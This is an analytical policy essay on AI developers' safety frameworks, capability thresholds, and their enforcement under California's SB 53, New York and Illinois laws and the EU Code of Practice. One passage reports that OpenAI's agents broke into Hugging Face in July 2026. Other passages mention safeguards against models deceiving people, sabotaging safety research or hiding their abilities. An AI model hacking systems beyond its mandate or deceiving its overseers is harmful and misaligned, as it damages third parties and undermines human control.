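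The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models, and the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five. The clearest difference was in a task that 68.8 per cent of that group completed, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this too fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons and is weaker evidence than the registered measure.

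After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent.

The trial was too small for a sequence this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.3 per cent.

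The group with AI models did get further. It had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why this doesn't settle the thresholds

Evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of a threshold would show that the company did not yet have to add the matching safeguards, but not that the threshold was set at the wrong level. Showing that would require evidence that models below the threshold already cause serious danger, or that models above it don't.

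The trial doesn't quite show that those models fell short, either. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to people with some technical training, and Anthropic gives a science or engineering degree as an example. Many of the participants had less training than that, and 18 per cent came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields, so the trial could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

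No result could settle whether a model meets the threshold unless "significantly" is given a number. If a regulator had defined it as tripling a novice's chance of success in a typical task, the trial would be decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not meet the threshold. The same data would be inconclusive if the regulator had required only that the chance rise by a quarter.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and people's skill in using them all keep improving. Their firmest conclusion is that written tests can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in the lab. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but novices with access to them did not do significantly better in the lab than novices without it. A regulator who relied on written tests would probably have overestimated how much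 those models helped beginners.

### Deciding that a model has crossed

While the trial was running, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it High for biological risk. The company had warned a month earlier that such a model was coming, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anthropic had introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before determining whether the model met its lower weapons threshold. The trial's participants used models from the same generation, including Opus 4.

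These decisions are compatible with the trial because they rest on a different burden of proof. Hong's team looked for evidence that models helped, whereas OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when a mistake could be irreversible, but a High rating does not show that a model has helped anyone.

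OpenAI's cyber decisions in 2026 began with the same kind of precaution and later became firmer. One of its models scored 27 per cent in a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another scored 76 per cent in November. Axios reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as having reached that level.

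Astra went from a suspected to a confirmed Critical rating in 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the suspicion on 7 August. The company had formed it only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to preliminary evidence. The rating was confirmed on 1 September.

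OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it find new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

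This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Either of the two abilities in the table is enough for a Critical rating, and OpenAI's announcement describes Astra in terms close to the first, which is attacking "many" well-protected systems. But the expert tests described in the announcement covered only two kinds of software, so OpenAI had to judge whether success there would extend to the rest. OpenAI acknowledges this step in its compliance document, where it calls such decisions a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Erring towards caution was reasonable here, but another company with the same results could have decided that two kinds of software did not count as "many" and looked for proof of the other ability.

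Anthropic treats the lower of its two weapons thresholds as reached and promises in its policy to maintain or improve the matching protections. It has judged that its models have not reached the higher threshold, but it changed the wording of that threshold in May 2026.

In Anthropic's February version, a model crossed the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the May version, the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because the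 model now has to be more capable to cross the threshold, while the weapon can be less damaging.

Two weeks after the change, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Under the February wording, that description would have met much of the test, and the result would have depended on how destructive the resulting weapons could be.

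This does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to accommodate Mythos 5. The newer wording is more specific, and it is easier to test whether a model can replace a named kind of expert than whether it "significantly" helps a team. But a company that can edit a threshold two weeks before applying it should expect people to ask whether it made the change to suit the model.

### Who could check

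At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Crossing a weapons threshold does not trigger this requirement. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

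At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Outside experts help test models, but under the framework, the company makes the decision.

Outsiders can check a cyber claim more easily than a biological one. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its newer test to the people who maintain the software, who could confirm that the flaws were real but not the wider judgment about "many" systems. With biological weapons, the most convincing evidence is often too dangerous to publish, and nobody can safely test the final step.

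The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that outsiders can measure part of the biological risk, though not quickly. They published their results six months after the last session, by which time the companies had newer models. They also weren't entirely independent of the industry, since one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. The researchers report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

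## Laws that enforce a developer's own safety framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and they risk a penalty if they don't. Before then, a company that broke a promise in its framework mostly risked bad publicity. The law enforces whatever framework the company currently has, so it works like dynamic adoption, except that the company that writes the rules also has to follow them.

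### How a policy becomes a duty

The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires only developers above its compute and revenue thresholds to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

The statute lists ten subjects that the framework has to cover, and the company writes the content for each. Among other things, the company has to describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and what protections it applies as a result. It also has to describe its use of outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

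The company can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

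The company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without anyone's approval. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not require the justification to be convincing.

The statute doesn't settle which version of a framework applies during those 30 days, when a company has changed its framework but not yet published the change. Suppose a company has promised that outside experts will test every new model before release. On 1 March it drops the promise internally, on 2 March it releases a model that no outsider has tested, and on 30 March it publishes the revised framework with its reasons. The company would argue that it changed its rules before the release and met the deadline. The Attorney General could reply that the old framework was still on the company's website on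 2 March and therefore still applied.

Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a long or repeated breach might cost several million. A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

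The legislature wrote in the act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. New York's legislature later adopted almost the same sentence. These statements are better evidence of borrowing than a shared number is, because in them the legislators credited the practice to the industry, though not to any particular company.

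### No duty to write a good framework

SB 53 does not require a framework to be adequate. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the enacted version does not either. It requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, but not to adopt them. A developer could therefore set its thresholds so high that no model it is likely to build would reach them, and promise very little below that level.

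The statute presumably sets some minimum, since it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A court might decide that a statement of good intentions doesn't qualify, but it would have a much harder time using this definition to reject a framework whose protocols are weak.

California has no routine check on compliance either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author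 of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents these features of Illinois's law as an advance on California. SB 53's special protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but California's general whistleblower law still protects their colleagues.

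### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten. New York's wording should make a vague framework easier to challenge, but a company could still comply by describing weak safeguards in detail.

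More importantly, New York, unlike California, will have a specialist regulator. The act creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can issue regulations and consider further reporting requirements. It probably can't dictate a company's thresholds, because the act only requires companies to describe their own. A developer that wants to report on internal risks less often than every three months will need the office's agreement, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to the act, while California's yearly review of its law covers only three definitions.

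New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California, New York does not require independent audits.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a safety framework requirement much like California's, with the same 30 days for a developer to publish a change to its framework and a justification for it. A large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the audit results.

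DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an "independent audit of compliance", but law firms differ slightly on what the auditor will check. Akerman says auditors will determine whether developers follow their own protocols. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* instead refers to compliance with the act's framework requirements, which suggests that an auditor would also check whether the framework covers every required subject. Neither description has the auditor decide whether the thresholds are in the right place or the safeguards are strong enough, so a developer whose framework allowed a dangerous release could go ahead with it and still pass the audit.

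A compliance audit is still useful. If a company promised to test its safeguards every quarter and then stopped, outsiders might never find out, but an auditor with access to its records should notice quickly. The developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, much as a bond issuer pays the agency that rates it, so the audit's value will depend heavily on how strictly Illinois applies the conflict-of-interest rules.

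The three laws are so similar that Dunne (2026) calls them an apparently coordinated set, with each state adding to the previous state's law. DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard for transparency. If so, that standard also lets companies choose their own level of protection.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said this was the first model it was treating as High risk for cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

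The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by leaving out safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring these protections for any model rated High in cybersecurity, which would mean that OpenAI had broken its own rule. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of autonomy, and so that the rule had never applied. The phrase "in conjunction with" came from the system card, in which OpenAI said it had tried to clarify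 wording in the framework that it considered "ambiguous".

OpenAI based that belief on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI seems to have used a different burden of proof for each condition. It assumed that the model's cyber abilities were High without definitive evidence, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy even though it had no definitive test for that either. The substitute tests' results may have been clear enough to justify the conclusion about autonomy, but if OpenAI had been as cautious there as it was about cyber abilities, it might have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

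Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Under SB 53, OpenAI had nothing further to publish if the system card only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the card narrowed the rule, that was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework and justify the change.

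SB 53 exempts false statements made in good faith, but it has no similar exemption for failing to follow a framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore owe a penalty for an honest mistake about its own rules. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would encourage companies to write them clearly, but SB 53 doesn't tell courts to do so.

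The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and would not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally answer this way, but it left other developers with no official guidance on how to read an ambiguous framework.

### The Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). However, a company violates the law's rule on frameworks if it skips a safeguard that its framework promises, even if no harm results.

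Critics therefore asked whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved appeared to meet the criteria for Critical cyber capabilities, for which the framework requires extra safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin's view. OpenAI first disclosed in August that its model Astra might be at the Critical level, and confirmed that rating on 1 September.

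The duty to add those safeguards could begin when a model acquires the ability or when the company decides that it has. OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the company, which favours the second reading. But that reading would make SB 53 much weaker, because a developer could postpone its legal duties by postponing the decision. If the duty begins when the model acquires the ability, a court could hear expert evidence and conclude that the company should have acted sooner.

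By early October, California's Department of Justice had opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Both legal theories are much older than SB 53, which expressly preserves companies' duties under other laws. A developer therefore cannot excuse reckless conduct merely by showing that its framework allowed it.

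By then OpenAI had also asked for a stronger SB 53. On 21 August it proposed that developers should have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. In this case it is documented that a regulated company proposed the wording. California's legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on the proposal.

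OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month. If that is the framework OpenAI must follow under SB 53, it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

### Anthropic's two documents

That "if" matters because a company may have more than one safety policy. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original pledge to pause if protections were not ready in time.

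SB 53 probably did not prevent this, because the pledge was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and not in the separate compliance framework it wrote to satisfy the statute. The Attorney General could argue that the policy also meets the statutory definition of a framework, since it is a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But the law requires "a" framework and penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", in the singular. A company that has published one document for this purpose therefore has the better argument that its other policies remain voluntary.

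SB 53 makes a company keep a promise only until the company withdraws it. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's argument about the collective action problem would probably have been sufficient justification.

SB 53 still covers some statements in the voluntary policy, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had performed a test when it knew it hadn't, it could owe a penalty. However, openly abandoning a promise in the policy is not a false statement.

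OpenAI also has a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. A lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex might have begun with an argument over which document OpenAI had to follow.

### The bargain with the companies

One argument for enforcing developers' own frameworks is that developers can describe a risk more precisely than a legislature could, because they have access to their models during training and to test results that nobody else has. They can also revise a framework within months, whereas most of OSHA's chemical limits still date from 1971. Without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of hypocrisy over GPT-5.3-Codex, but could not have cited a statutory duty for OpenAI to follow its framework.

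The main objection is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If one developer promises ten safeguards and applies nine, while another promises three and applies all three, only the first has broken the law, even though it applies three times as many safeguards. A lawyer advising the first company would have good reason to recommend a shorter list or vaguer wording. Johnston described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

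There is little evidence so far that companies have weakened their frameworks for this reason. Anthropic gave a different explanation for dropping its pledge, which was probably not legally binding. Publication also puts some pressure on companies to keep their frameworks strong, because journalists, customers and employees can compare them. But companies could avoid legal risk without appearing to promise less by moving their more ambitious promises into voluntary documents.

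Regulators in other industries have long used this approach, which scholars call management-based regulation. The government requires a firm to plan how it will control a hazard and then follow the plan. American meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could occur, sets its own limits there, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it meets them.

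The meat rules go further than California's SB 53, which does not require a developer to show that its safeguards work and gives no official the power to reject a framework for being too weak. A meat plant must show that its plan controls the hazards it has identified, and federal inspectors can find the plan inadequate. Government laboratories also test meat for salmonella, so regulators have some evidence of results as well as paperwork.

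Such a requirement would be harder to add for AI because nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe, whereas a meat plant can test on batch after batch whether its cooking process kills salmonella. A regulator could still demand proof of narrower claims. For example, if a framework relied on a filter to block dangerous biology questions, the regulator could require the developer to show how often the filter failed when outside experts tried to get past it.

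## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California requires large developers to write safety frameworks but gives no official the power to reject a weak one. The European Union also has developers write their own frameworks, but a public authority can judge whether they satisfy the law. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which thirteen outside experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, links the law to these frameworks.

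### From the AI Act to the code

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify how much risk is too much. Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply the detail.

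As far as the public record goes, the idea of codes of practice came from governments. Neither the Council of member states nor the European Parliament had proposed them in its own version of the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed untested rules for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators then added codes of practice to the text in closed talks, which have no public record.

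A code has legal weight only after the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, find that it adequately covers the Act's duties. They published that finding for this code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. Article 55(2) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) lets a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request.

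Signing the code has a fairly modest legal effect. A company that meets a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Signing the code brings no such presumption. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could accept that a company had followed every measure and still find that it had broken the Act.

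The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that gives the code "general validity within the Union" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 117*). Article 56 treats this step as separate from the assessment of the code's adequacy, so Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* seems to be mistaken in saying that the 2025 endorsement had already given the code general validity.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the practical advantages of signing. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. One way to do this is a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures, so even a company that rejects the code may end up measuring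 itself against it. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

Both signatories and non-signatories risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this maximum is far higher than California's $1 million per violation.

A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and then invite signatories to sign the updated text. A company could therefore decline a stricter version and prove compliance in its own way instead. This gives companies some say over future changes to the code, but none over the Act.

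### What the code fixes and what the company fills in

A signatory to the safety chapter commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework, much like the documents that companies had promised at Seoul. It must always consider four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
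- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

The drafters described the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". President Biden's 2023 order had used a similar phrase, and recital 110 of the AI Act also mentions lowered barriers to entry. The drafters could therefore have taken this wording from public sources rather than from a company.

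Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define its own "systemic risk tiers" for each specified risk. These tiers are capability thresholds, and the company must explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

| Element | What the code fixes | What the company supplies |
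|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must consider | Any others it identifies |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached | The ability that defines each tier |
| Acceptable risk | The company must explain how it decides | The level of risk it accepts |
| Justification | The company must show how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable | The argument and evidence |
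| Safety margin | "Appropriate", with allowance for uncertain tests, future improvements and safeguards that fail | The size of the margin |
| Result | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable | The finding that they are |

OpenAI's compliance document takes its description of biological risk from the code and its upper tiers from the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had published three months earlier. It is debatable whether the High tier is "measurable", as Measure 4.1 requires, because the tier's definition depends on the word "meaningful".

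A company with no framework can start from a template by METR (2025), which contains sample wording and blanks to fill in. In an older version, METR gave an example of an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks but warned that its sample language "is not prescribed by the Code of Practice".

The code sets no numerical threshold for harm like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do this in words, such as by rating a disaster "unlikely" and its impact "high". Two companies could therefore agree on what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, yet one could release it while the other held it back. Both would comply with the code if they could justify their criteria.

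The drafters were more specific about theft. Every signatory must protect its models against non-state outside attackers, which the code defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description may come from a RAND report on securing model weights, which the drafters refer to elsewhere. They were evidently willing to set a common level when they thought they had a good enough basis for one.

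The code exempts from its security rules any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. But it also means that one company can end another's security commitments by publishing the weights of a more capable model. California avoided a similar problem in its definition of catastrophic risk, which does not let developers point to a rival's model.

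### The duty to justify

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it a safeguard that they must define that level in advance. It says this prevents a company from adjusting the level just before deciding whether to release a model.

A signatory to the Code can update its framework whenever it considers this appropriate, without asking permission. It must record how and why it made the change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. These rules would not have prevented a change like the one Anthropic made to its higher weapons threshold two weeks before publishing its verdict on Mythos 5, but they would have given a regulator the company's reasons and a basis for questioning them.

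The AI Office also sees more than the public. By the time a model goes on the market, it should normally have a report that explains in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and includes the relevant test results and samples of the model's answers. It also receives the framework without redactions. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the framework itself is public, apart from redactions.

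Some of the code's general terms depend on what the industry accepts. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. The code therefore gives legal weight to industry practice as it changes, which is close to dynamic adoption. A framework must go further and be "state of the art", which the drafters define as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This lets the AI Office object if all the companies settle for the same weak method, though the office would have to show that a better one exists.

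The code is also lenient towards older models. A company can treat a model released before the code's publication as a "safe reference model", even if it never went through the code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is no more dangerous than the reference model, the company has less to test and publish. The drafters therefore assumed by default that the models of mid-2025 were acceptable, although Anthropic was already applying extra protections to one of its own as a precaution.

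Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but as a signatory of the Code it is still committed under Measure 4.2 not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Anthropic defines what is unacceptable, which weakens the commitment, but it has to defend that definition to the AI Office.

The reporting rules leave companies much less discretion. A signatory has ten days from learning of its model's involvement to report a single death that the model directly or indirectly caused. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face, which fell below California's reporting threshold, would probably count as a serious breach.

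### Who wrote the code

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting that September. The Commission had appointed thirteen unpaid independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and finished in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

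Nine of the thirteen chairs wrote the safety chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper that mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold. The chairs could adopt rules even if most participants opposed them.

Companies that develop models had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this had given the companies privileged access. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the workshop list. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants could vote for the questions. These organisations could not unmute themselves in meetings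 and could react to comments only with emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to model providers. A better defence would have been that the Act itself treats model providers and other participants differently. Article 56(3) provides for model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers also know most about how their models work, and only they can sign the code. Google, by contrast, complained that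 other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and the paying members of another, the think tank CEPS, included the largest technology companies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. The summaries could have influenced the text, because the chairs were unlikely to read every submission in full, but the groups did not identify a passage that the consultants had changed.

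Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

In a joint statement available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the safety chapter described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They can't easily answer detailed questions about who persuaded them of what, because all thirteen experts signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

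### How discrimination became optional

One definition changed as model providers had asked. The second draft, of December 2024, required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft then sent member states confidential papers arguing that assessing this risk should be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both papers and found that they made the request in identical wording.

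In the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". A company would have to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The campaign groups concluded that the companies had got what they wanted.

The papers prove that the companies asked for this change before it happened, but not that it happened because they asked. The chairs may have moved discrimination for a legal reason, which the companies could also have raised. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blames the change on a narrow interpretation of the Act and objects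 that recital 110 expressly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The identical wording also does not prove that Google and Microsoft coordinated directly, since both could have copied it from a trade association.

ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament also protested, urging Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy.

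The final text partly reverses this change. Discrimination is now among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when listing possible risks, so they can no longer ignore it altogether. But a company can still drop discrimination from its list if it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, which it cannot do for a specified risk such as cyberattacks.

The copyright rules also softened between the second and third drafts. The second draft would have required signatories to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others, while the third would have required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected to the earlier wording.

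The companies had some leverage because the code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist had warned that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code nobody signed would be "a joke", so the drafters had to give the companies enough to get their signatures.

### Who signed

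Twenty-six companies signed the code at first. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made much the same objection to the second draft, calling it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper.

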